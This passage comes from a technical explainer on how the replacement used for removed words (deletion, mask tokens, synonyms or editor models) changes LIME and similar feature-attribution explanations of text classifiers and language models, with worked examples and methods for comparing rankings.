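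Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used six attribution methods to select the words to remove, from the top 10% to the top 50%. They deleted the words, replaced them with an unknown-word token or a mask token, or blocked attention to them. They also used three other language models, which they call editors, to fill the gaps with new words. They counted an altered text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of a sample of 200 original texts. About 1% of unaltered texts should fail this test.

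The table shows the share of altered SST-2 film-review sentences that failed. Each range goes from the lowest to the highest figure across the six attribution methods, and the last row also covers all three editors.

| Replacement | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-trained Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| unknown-word token | 0.6–3.4% | 97.3–100% |
| mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–99.5% |
| blocked attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
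| deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–83.8% |
| an editor's words | 0.4–2.4% | 0.7–10.9% |

The mask token disrupted the instruction-trained model at least as much as deletion did, whichever method chose the words. By contrast, Hase and colleagues found that [MASK] and blocked attention disturbed a BERT classifier least. The effect of deletion varied widely depending on which words were removed. Results were similar for news articles, where 86–98% of texts failed with the mask token and 5–8% with an editor's words.

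These percentages measure how improbable the text is, not how erratic the model's answer is. A token that rarely occurs in training is improbable wherever it appears, so a text with several such tokens could fail the test even if the model handled the gaps sensibly. The low figures for the fine-tuned model are also hard to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take them to mean that fine-tuning makes a model more resilient to altered inputs. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language needed to recognise unusual text, so the test may work less well on fine-tuned models.

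Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also tested whether the replacement changes which attribution method looks most faithful. An editor replaces the 10% of words that a method ranks highest, to change the model's prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the editor replaces 20%, and so on up to 50%. A method does well if replacing few words changes the prediction. They repeated the test with the other four replacements and compared the resulting rankings of the attribution methods.

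All the replacements gave similar rankings of the attribution methods for the fine-tuned model, but only the three editors' rankings agreed well with one another for the instruction-trained model. The choice of replacement therefore affected which attribution method seemed best, at least for a model used without fine-tuning.

The editors may have an unfair advantage over the mask token because they choose words to produce a target label, like the boundary infills in LIME-LLM, but this cannot fully explain the results, since the same editors agreed with the mask token on the fine-tuned model. A more serious weakness is that the instruction-trained model's prediction seldom changed. On SST-2, each method changed it for at most 34.5% of the sentences, whichever editor filled the gaps. The remaining sentences reached the 50% limit, so many of the rankings must contain ties.

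The experiment provides little evidence about LIME itself. The most similar of the six methods was KernelSHAP, which also fits a linear model to altered inputs. On the fine-tuned model, an editor had to replace an average of 44.1% of the words in SST-2 sentences when using KernelSHAP, compared with 44.6% when choosing words at random. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh do not report what KernelSHAP substituted for removed words or how many samples it used, and either could explain the poor result.

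SyntaxShap's test on Mistral 7B showed little difference between blocking attention to tokens and replacing them with random ones, but it did not include a fixed placeholder.

### What current tools do

*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how to explain a language model's answer to a prompt with Captum, an open-source library from Meta. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced MExGen, which extends LIME and SHAP to documents that a model summarises or answers questions about. PIZZA, from Leap Laboratories, works with models that users can reach only through a company's interface.

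*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), which compares many sampled answers instead of just two. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026), the newest of the five tools, uses a small open model to explain a closed model's answer.

| Tool | Replacement | Output measured | Test of the replacement |
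|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | a value chosen by the user, or drawn from a list | log-probability of an answer | none reported |
| MExGen | deletion | log-probability of the original answer, or its similarity to a new one | BERT's words brought no measurable benefit (no figures) |
| PIZZA | deletion, a chosen token or a nearby token | change in the answer's probability or meaning | left for future work |
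| DBSA | synonyms written by GPT-4 | difference between two sets of sampled answers | synonyms worked better than word2vec's suggestions (no figures) |
| RoPE-LIME | not stated | a smaller model's predictions for a fixed answer | none reported |

### Replacing one fact with another

Captum's developers recommend a replacement that fits the context, so that the prompt still reads naturally. Their example prompt is "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include", which the model continues with golf, hiking and cooking. The user turns the prompt into a template with five slots and supplies an alternative for each: "Sarah" for "Dave", "Seattle" for "Palm Coast", "WA" for "FL", "doctor" for "lawyer" and "Her" for "His".

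Each substitution asks a narrower question than "Does this word matter?"

| Substitution | Question | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dave → Sarah | Does the model expect different hobbies for Dave than for Sarah? | effects that both names share, such as making the person sound American |
| Palm Coast → Seattle | Does living in this Florida city rather than Seattle change the answer? | effects of living in any city on the coast |
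| lawyer → doctor | Does being a lawyer rather than a doctor change the answer? | effects of having any well-paid profession |

If the model associates golf with well-paid people in general, "lawyer" and "doctor" may raise the probability of "golf" by the same amount. "Lawyer" then gets an attribution near zero if "doctor" replaces it, but could get a large one if "plumber" does, although the model and the original prompt are the same.

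Miglani and colleagues published Shapley values for this prompt. One value is above 1. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the values must be changes in log-probability, which Captum usually uses for a given answer.

| Word | Golf | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
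| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

An attribution of 1.08 means that "Palm Coast" makes golf almost three times as probable as its replacement does, on average. Its value for hiking is −0.88, but if the replacement was Seattle, which is close to mountains, this may be because the model associates Seattle with hiking. The negative value therefore doesn't show that the model associates Palm Coast with a dislike of hiking. Likewise, the negative value of "Dave" for cooking could mean that the model associates cooking with the names that replaced it.

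Captum can also draw the replacement from a list, such as common first names. The developers' description suggests they did this for the name in their published example. Drawing from a list makes the result depend less on one arbitrary name, but the user still has to choose the names on the list.

Even natural replacements can produce odd prompts when combined. Shapley values and LIME both mix original words with replacements, so the model may receive "Dave lives in Seattle, FL" followed by "Her personal interests". Five slots with two values each allow 32 prompts, and 24 of these have a mismatched city and state, a mismatched name and pronoun, or both. Miglani and colleagues suggest treating each pair as a single feature. This leaves three features and eight prompts, all consistent, but the user can no longer separate the effect of "Dave" from that of "His".

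In another example, Miglani and colleagues explained why a model labelled a film review "Positive" after a prompt containing four labelled reviews as examples. They measured each example's effect against leaving it out. All four got negative attributions, and the lowest (−0.28) belonged to the only example labelled "Positive". They call this surprising. It may be because removing an example also removes a demonstration of the task's format, which has nothing to do with sentiment. Replacing the positive example with another positive review would keep the format the same and show only whether that particular review mattered.

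### Deleting parts of a document

MExGen deletes words, phrases or whole sentences. Deleting a sentence often leaves a text that a person could have written, so the gap itself is less likely to affect the model's output. MExGen first scores large units and then divides only the most important ones into smaller pieces. Its version of LIME, C-LIME, removes only a few units at a time, whereas LIME removes about half the words on average.

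The score can still depend on more than the missing information. In a diagram of the method, a model answers that Beyoncé "was born and raised in Houston". When the sentence about Houston is missing, the model answers that the information is not in the context, and the similarity score is 0.01. When only "and raised" is missing, the model answers that she was born in Houston. This still answers the question of where she was born, but the score drops to 0.4.

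Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested how much the choice of score affects C-LIME's rankings. They explained summaries written by DistilBART, a small summarisation model, using six scores: log-probability and five measures that compare texts. The rankings from log-probability had an average rank correlation of only 0.43 to 0.58 with those from the text measures, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The five text measures agreed better with one another, at 0.68 to 0.95. C-LIME always deleted the units, so the replacement cannot have caused these differences. A comparison of two replacements therefore needs to use the same score for both.

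They also tried filling gaps with BERT's suggestions and saw no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string. They give no figures, but this agrees with the mixed results in *Double Trouble*. The explanations may still have changed without getting better or worse on average.

MExGen usually beat SHAP's method for long texts in its paper's main test, which deletes the highest-ranked units and measures how far the score falls. On DistilBART's summaries of news articles from one dataset, MExGen's C-LIME averaged 13.6 and SHAP 9.4 (higher is better). But the test deletes units, as MExGen does, so it favoured MExGen if SHAP kept its default replacement. The test also stops at about 20% of the text, which suits a method that removes little at a time.

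Asking the model which parts of the document it used requires no replacement. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried this too, and the model's own rankings usually did worse than MExGen's. The gap was large for Granite-3.3, which has 8 billion parameters, but small for the much larger DeepSeek-V3. On one set of news articles, DeepSeek-V3's own rankings scored 13.5 and MExGen's three methods scored between 13.5 and 14.1. The test again deleted text, so it may also understate the quality of the model's own rankings.

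### Deleting parts of an instruction

PIZZA's example shows why a prompt's instructions are harder to handle than its facts. In the prompt, Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", and John then enters the room. The prompt asks what John thinks is in the box and ends with "Answer in 1 word", and GPT-3.5 answered incorrectly. PIZZA gave "apple" an attribution of 0.36, "word" 0.31 and "1" 0.27, while each part of "pencils" got only 0.09.

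Leap concluded that the request for a one-word answer mattered more than the contents of the box. This is true if the attributions of the instruction's four words are added together, giving 0.98, but adding attributions favours longer phrases. The single word with the highest attribution is "apple".

The instruction controls the length of the answer as well as its content. If PIZZA deletes "1", the prompt ends with "Answer in word", and the model may write a full sentence instead. The original one-word answer then becomes less probable, even if the sentence says the same thing about John. Measuring the change in meaning instead of the change in probability would reduce this problem, though a short answer and a full sentence may still score as different.

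Leap then changed the instruction and got a better answer. This supports the explanation more directly than the attributions do, because the new prompt was a normal request. But it is only one example, and an instruction that allows a longer answer may help with many questions, whatever caused the original mistake.

PIZZA can also replace a token with a similar one. For closed models, it uses GPT-2's tokenizer and embeddings to find similar tokens, because the models' own are unavailable. Tokens that are close together in GPT-2's embeddings may be further apart in those of the model PIZZA is explaining. Leap acknowledges that this could hide important details.

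### Replacing a word with a synonym

DBSA replaces one word at a time with synonyms and has the model answer each prompt many times. It converts the answers into embeddings and measures the distance between the answers to the original prompt and those to the altered one, allowing for the variation within each group:

$$E = 2\,\overline{d(Y, Y')} - \overline{d(Y, Y)} - \overline{d(Y', Y')}$$

*Y* and *Y′* are the two groups of answers, and each bar means an average distance between pairs. If both prompts lead to the same range of answers, *E* should be close to zero. A permutation test shuffles the answers between the groups to estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance at least as large.

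When a synonym replaces a word, the word's score measures how much the model's answer depends on the wording. If "serious" replaces "severe" in a medical prompt and the answers stay the same, "severe" gets a low score, even though the model may still rely heavily on the fact that both words express. Deleting the word would test whether that fact matters. A synonym is the better replacement for an auditor who wants to know whether small changes in phrasing alter medical advice.

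DBSA's definition of sensitivity divides the change in the answers by the size of the change in the word, but its algorithm leaves out this division, so a word can score higher because it has no close synonym. In the paper's example of a legal contract, "California" was among the most important words. GPT-4 can replace "agreement" with "contract", but a synonym for "California" is harder to find. If GPT-4 chose another state, the new prompt would describe a contract under different law, and "California" would get a high score partly because its replacement was so different.

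Rauba and colleagues compared several distance measures, sample sizes and language models, but do not report comparing synonyms with deletion or a masking token. In their tests on a medical prompt, the models ranked the words very differently. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and no pair of models exceeded 0.44. They interpret this as a real difference between models, but none of the five highest-ranked words in their medical example had a statistically significant effect, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

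### Explaining one model with another

RoPE-LIME queries the closed model only once, to get the answer. In Picov and Goru's experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote the answer, and Qwen-8B, a smaller open model, processed the altered prompts. RoPE-LIME measures how much Qwen's predictions for the answer's tokens change, then fits a weighted linear model as LIME does. The closed model never receives an altered prompt, so the effect of the replacement depends entirely on Qwen. If a placeholder has no effect on Qwen but GPT-4o-mini would treat it as redacted text, the explanation will not show that difference.

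Picov and Goru describe the altered prompts as "masked" but do not state what, if anything, replaces the masked tokens. They mention that masking shifts the positions of other tokens, which suggests they deleted the tokens, since replacing each one with a single placeholder would leave the positions unchanged.

In RoPE-LIME, unlike in LIME, the replacement can also affect how much weight a sample gets. RoPE-LIME compares the embeddings of the altered and original prompts and gives a sample less weight the further apart they are. A placeholder with an unusual embedding could therefore change both a sample's score and its weight in the regression.

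Picov and Goru marked the five most influential words in each of 50 questions. Measured against their choices, RoPE-LIME had a ROC-AUC of 0.563, only slightly better than chance (0.5). gSMILE, which sends every altered prompt to the closed model, scored 0.431. Agreement with people's choices cannot show whether Qwen relies on the same words as GPT-4o-mini.

### Should an attribution claim name its replacement?

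Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract*, argues that many disagreements about explanations of language models arise because researchers leave the question unstated. He proposes that every attribution claim specify five things:

- the score, such as a log-probability
- what stays fixed
- the output being explained
- the process by which the model generates text
- the features that can receive attribution.

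His example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the earlier French words can receive attribution, they may get most of the credit for "noir", because they help the model predict it. If only the prompt can receive attribution, "black" gets most of the credit. Both results can be correct, but only the second shows which part of the prompt led to "noir". Similarly, if the earlier words of a summary can receive attribution, someone investigating an invented name in it could wrongly conclude that the source document played no part.

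The paper specifies that features held fixed keep their actual values, but none of the five items requires researchers to state what happens to the features that change. It mentions deletion, masking and replacement as ways to test an attribution, and notes that the path used by integrated gradients is a design choice.

For the Captum prompt, two researchers could both explain the log-probability of "golf", use the same model, keep the same words fixed and compute an attribution only for "Palm Coast". If one replaces it with Seattle and the other with Miami, they could get different attributions even though their contracts are identical. Nguyen claims that several existing methods no longer conflict once researchers name their contracts, but methods with the same contract can still disagree because they use different replacements.

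The replacement is part of the question an explanation answers. When we replace Palm Coast with Seattle, we ask why the model expects golf in Palm Coast rather than in Seattle, and we ask a different question when we replace it with Miami. A full description of the method would also include the replacement, since Nguyen wants researchers to evaluate each method together with its contract. But the replacement is not just a technical choice like the number of samples, which affects only how precisely a method estimates its answer.

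For diffusion language models, the contract already depends on a replacement. These models refine a whole text in several stages, and Nguyen defines a stage's score as the change in the output's log-probability when a researcher alters that stage. He lists three ways to alter it, including skipping the stage and substituting another step. These could give different scores, so even this definition is incomplete until the researcher chooses one.

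The replacement should therefore be a sixth item in the contract, together with the list or language model that supplies any sampled words.

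## How can you check whether an explanation depends on the replacement?

You can check an explanation by running LIME on the same text with several replacements, keeping the random choice of removed words the same, and comparing the rankings. Repeating LIME with one replacement and new random choices then shows how much the ranking changes by chance. The check needs only the classifier's scores, so it works with any classifier that LIME can explain.

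### The procedure

1. Choose at least three replacements that differ in kind, such as deletion, the tokenizer's mask token and a neutral word. [UNK], [PAD] and UNKWORDZ would be a poor set, because none of them belongs in an ordinary sentence and they could agree by sharing a fault.
2. Draw LIME's random rows of zeros and ones once and save them.
3. Convert every row into text once per replacement, and score all the texts for the same class.
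4. Fit the surrogate to each set of scores with the same sample weights, and keep the coefficients of all the words, not just the top ten.
5. Compare the rankings.
6. Repeat one replacement with new random rows, ideally ten times, and compare those rankings with one another.

You can compare replacements in the LIME package by keeping `bow=False` in every run and changing only `mask_string`, with an empty string for deletion. Each replacement needs a new explainer with the same `random_state`, because an explainer that has already run continues with new random numbers. With the default `bow=True`, the deletion run would group repeated words, so its rows would no longer match those of the other runs.

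If the classifier is deterministic and both explanations use the same rows, any difference between them comes from the replacement. But the difference on one set of rows may be unusually large or small by chance, so it helps to repeat the comparison on several sets and check whether the same words' weights change in the same direction.

A user who runs LIME only once also has to know whether the difference is larger than LIME's ordinary variation. Patel (2026) shows in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* how this comparison can mislead. Patel rounded people's ages into a few groups before passing them to a random forest, then compared LIME's explanations with and without rounding for 120 people. Each comparison used the same random samples, but Patel estimated LIME's noise by comparing runs with different samples. In three of the six versions, the attribution of age changed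 significantly less than the noise. Patel points out that this means the effect of rounding was small relative to the noise, not that rounding had no effect.

A fairer comparison uses different rows in each run, whether or not the replacement changes. Suppose two runs with the same replacement have an average top-three overlap of 0.80, and two runs with different replacements have an average overlap of 0.50. Only the drop from 0.80 to 0.50 is due to the replacement. If both averages were 0.80, a user could not distinguish the effect of changing the replacement from that of rerunning LIME. Replacements that sample words at random add more noise, so they need their own repeated runs.

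A text of up to 12 distinct words has at most 4,096 versions, fewer than LIME's default 5,000 samples, so you don't need to sample. You can avoid run-to-run noise by scoring each version once and multiplying its usual weight by the probability that LIME would draw it. For a version with *s* of *d* words missing, this probability is 1/*d* divided by the number of possible sets of *s* words.

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends either this kind of deterministic sampling or a fixed random seed. A fixed seed makes an explanation reproducible but no more accurate, since the user gets the same accidental ranking every time.

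### How much does LIME change by itself?

*Green LIME* (2025) identifies instability between runs as the most frequent criticism of LIME. Burger, Chen and Le (2023) measured this instability for text in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* by repeating explanations on the same text and classifier. The ranges below cover BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

| Texts | Average length in tokens | Words compared | Share that stayed in the list |
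|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews | 230 | top five | 82–83% |
| descriptions of symptoms | 29 | top three | 76–88% |
| tweets | 11 | top two | 87–93% |

On average, almost one of the top five words in a long film review changes between runs. Their order is even less stable. For the film reviews, the average rank correlation within the top five was only 0.48 to 0.66, with negative correlations counted as zero.

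These figures may not hold for the LIME package, because Burger and colleagues used ELI5's version, which removes words differently and fits a different surrogate. They also used between 1,500 and 4,500 samples, depending on the dataset. In a separate test on film reviews, they found that below about 4,000 samples, even slightly changing the number of samples produced very different explanations. They criticise an earlier study for using only 500, which made LIME look less stable than it is.

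Sampling noise shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that adding samples can be impractical when the classifier is slow, since scoring them takes most of the time.

The amount of noise varies between texts, so measuring it on the text in question is better than relying on published averages. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts, using simple classifiers based on word counts. For one post about cryptography, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" as the top three words in every run. For posts from the Christianity and atheism groups, the selected words could differ between runs.

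Results for tabular data vary too. In Patel's experiment, which had 12 features, two runs of LIME typically agreed on all of the top three, and the median rank correlation was 0.944. In *S-LIME* (2021), LIME selected five features in each of 100 runs on one breast cancer case, but selected only three consistently.

LIME's R², which measures the surrogate's fit, cannot replace these comparisons. Patel found a median R² between 0.543 and 0.545 in every version of the experiment, including those where the attribution of age changed by more than the noise.

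### Comparing two rankings

Suppose a classifier labels a review negative, and LIME explains that label once with each of two replacements. The attributions in the table are invented, and the ranks are by absolute size.

| Word | Attribution with deletion | Rank | Attribution with [MASK] | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | +0.30 | 1 | +0.19 | 2 |
| confusing | +0.21 | 2 | +0.27 | 1 |
| funny | −0.12 | 3 | −0.08 | 4 |
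| plot | +0.06 | 4 | −0.02 | 5 |
| ending | +0.03 | 5 | +0.10 | 3 |

The top three words are "dull", "confusing" and "funny" with deletion, and "confusing", "dull" and "ending" with [MASK]. Two words are in both lists and four are in at least one, so the Jaccard similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. For two lists of three words, this measure can only be 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, so changing a single word lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

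Kendall's rank correlation looks at every pair of words. If *C* pairs have the same order in both rankings and *D* pairs have the opposite order, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Five words form ten pairs. Three of them change order: "dull" and "confusing", "funny" and "ending", and "plot" and "ending". The correlation is therefore (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. It would be 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Both lists must contain the same words, which is another reason to keep all the coefficients.

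Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list and can also compare lists that share only some words. Let *A_k* be the share of the first *k* words that the two lists have in common. The measure is a weighted average of these shares:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p^{\,k-1} A_k$$

The parameter *p*, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the weights fall. In the example, the shares for the first five depths are 0, 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 1, and the share stays at 1 after that because both lists contain the same five words. The rank-biased overlap is 0.44 with *p* = 0.5 and 0.85 with *p* = 0.9, so the value means little unless the researcher also reports *p*.

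Software that stops the sum at the fifth word would give even identical lists a score of only 0.41 with *p* = 0.9. Researchers typically report an extended version that estimates the sum beyond the end of the lists, according to *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024). Corsi and Urbano also found that breaking ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, makes rankings look more alike than they are. Ranking words by their full coefficients is therefore better than ranking them by rounded ones, because rounding can create ties.

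The last measure is the share of words whose attribution changes sign. Here only "plot" does, so the share is 1/5, or 20%. Attributions close to zero can change sign by chance, so this count should leave out words whose attributions are smaller than the noise.

You can check whether LIME's top-ranked word changed by computing the overlap for the top word instead of the top three. In the example, this overlap is 0 because LIME ranks "dull" first with deletion and "confusing" first with [MASK]. The other measures can miss such a change. If only "dull" and "confusing" swapped places, the top-three overlap would be 1, Kendall's correlation would be 0.8, and no sign would change.

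The choice of similarity measure can decide the conclusion. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared two LIME explanations of a patient's description of heartburn. Their similarity ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure. The 0.10 came from a measure the paper calls Kendall's tau, but the paper's formula counts the positions where the two lists have different words. All five positions differ in the example above, so this formula would give a similarity of zero, while the usual Kendall's tau is 0.4.

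The same paper also tried to push the similarity of LIME's explanations below 50% by replacing words in the texts with similar ones. This worked for 88% of tweets and 98% of symptom descriptions with Jaccard similarity, but for only 7% and 8% with rank-biased overlap at *p* = 0.9. Anyone testing replacements should therefore choose the measure before looking at the results.

### Testing the replacement on its own

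A quick way to look for a biased masking token is to have the model score a text made up only of that token, repeated once for each word in the original. The length should match because a token's neutrality can vary with length. For deletion, the equivalent is an empty text. Under Lu's condition, from the section on other attribution methods, a neutral token should lead the model to give each class a probability equal to that class's share of the training data.

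A score far from this level suggests that each masking token pushes the classifier towards one class. Suppose the neutral logit is 0 and a text of 20 masking tokens has a logit of 1.4. In an additive classifier, each masking token then adds 0.07, so every word's attribution is too low by 0.07. This matters little for a word with an attribution of 1.50, but a word with −0.03 should have 0.04, which changes its sign.

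An experiment on Wikipedia comments suggests that this bias can be large. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, replaced the tokens of each comment with [UNK], starting with the most important, until a toxicity classifier changed its prediction. The RoBERTa classifier kept its prediction for 86% of the comments however many tokens they replaced. The BERT classifier did so for only 9%, although the two classifiers did about equally well on unaltered comments.

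About 91% of comments in the dataset's validation set are not toxic. If the tested sample had a similar mix, BERT must have labelled most harmless comments toxic once they contained enough [UNK] tokens. Running BERT once on a row of [UNK] tokens would probably have revealed this. LIME with [UNK] would make ordinary words in such comments look like evidence against toxicity, only because BERT treats [UNK] as evidence for it.

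Another test, which takes little compute, is to replace only words that should not matter, such as "the" and "and". If the score is 0.91 for the original text, 0.90 after deletion and 0.70 with [MASK], the [MASK] tokens are probably lowering it. If every replacement lowers the score to about 0.70, the classifier probably uses those words. The test words should rank low with every replacement, since a low rank with only one replacement may just mean that the classifier treats the word and that replacement alike.

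A replacement can pass both tests and still distort the ranking, because its effect may depend on the words around it. In the "not good" example from the section on rankings, replacement B scored −0.4 on its own. If that score were 0 and the others stayed the same, B would look neutral, but LIME would still give "good" a more negative coefficient (−0.7) than "not" (−0.3).

Crothers and colleagues give an example in which replacing words with [UNK] and deleting them led to similar predictions for a nearly empty text but not for a fuller one. A classifier gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. With only "words" left, the probability was 94.8% using [UNK] and 94.6% using deletion. With only "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" removed, it was 71.7% using [UNK] and 88.0% using deletion.

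Subtracting one explanation from the other, word by word, can reveal such effects, because every word would have the same difference if the classifier were additive in its logits. If the attributions of "dull", "confusing" and the other three words above are in logits, the differences between deletion and [MASK] are +0.11, −0.06, −0.04, +0.08 and −0.07. If these differences are larger than the noise, the effect of the replacement depends on which word is missing, either because words interact or because their positions matter.

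The argument for these tests is based on simple classifiers. Crothers and colleagues measured classifier scores, not LIME's rankings, so their results do not show how well the tests predict an unstable explanation.

### Choosing a replacement and reporting it

The replacement should match the comparison that the user has in mind.

| Question | Replacement |
|---|---|
| How does the word change the score, compared with leaving it out? | deletion |
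| How does it change the score, compared with not knowing which word is there? | a mask token that the classifier learned to treat as missing information |
| How does it change the score, compared with what people usually write there? | words sampled from a list or from similar texts |

This advice rests on reasoning. An experiment can show how a classifier responds to [MASK], but not which question the user wants to answer.

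Experiments, including retraining tests by Hase and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues, give some support to the advice to prefer a replacement that the classifier was trained on. Crothers and colleagues found that replacing just two important tokens with [UNK] moved the classifier's internal representations of short film-review sentences far from those of the training data. None of these experiments measured LIME's word rankings, so we can only infer that the results apply to LIME's explanations of text.

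The two pieces of advice conflict when a user wants to compare a word with an unknown one but the classifier never trained with a mask token. The explanation then needs a second one beside it, made with a different replacement, because the first may mostly reflect how the classifier handles an unfamiliar token.

Anyone who publishes a LIME explanation should state the replacement, the number of samples and the kernel width (the bandwidth from the first section). There is direct evidence from text that the last two matter. Burger and colleagues found that too few samples make explanations unstable, and Mardaoui and Garreau found that the kernel width can change the sign of a word's coefficient. The direct evidence that the replacement matters comes mainly from LIME on images.

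The explanation should separate the words that rank near the top with every replacement from those that do not. The table shows one way to do this, using invented results. It counts how often each word was among the top three in ten runs with each replacement.

| Word | Deletion | [MASK] | "thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| confusing | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| funny | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| ending | 1 | 8 | 3 |
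| plot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Dull" and "confusing" belong in the main explanation, while "funny" and "ending" need a note that their importance depends on the replacement. The case for separating the words again rests on reasoning. Agreement between replacements does not prove that an explanation is faithful, because a classifier that gives erratic scores to any text with gaps could distort the explanations from all three in the same way.

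If the top word depends on the replacement, the report should name both words and the comparison used for each. For the review above, it could state that "dull" contributed most to the negative label compared with leaving the word out, and that "confusing" contributed most compared with replacing the word with [MASK].
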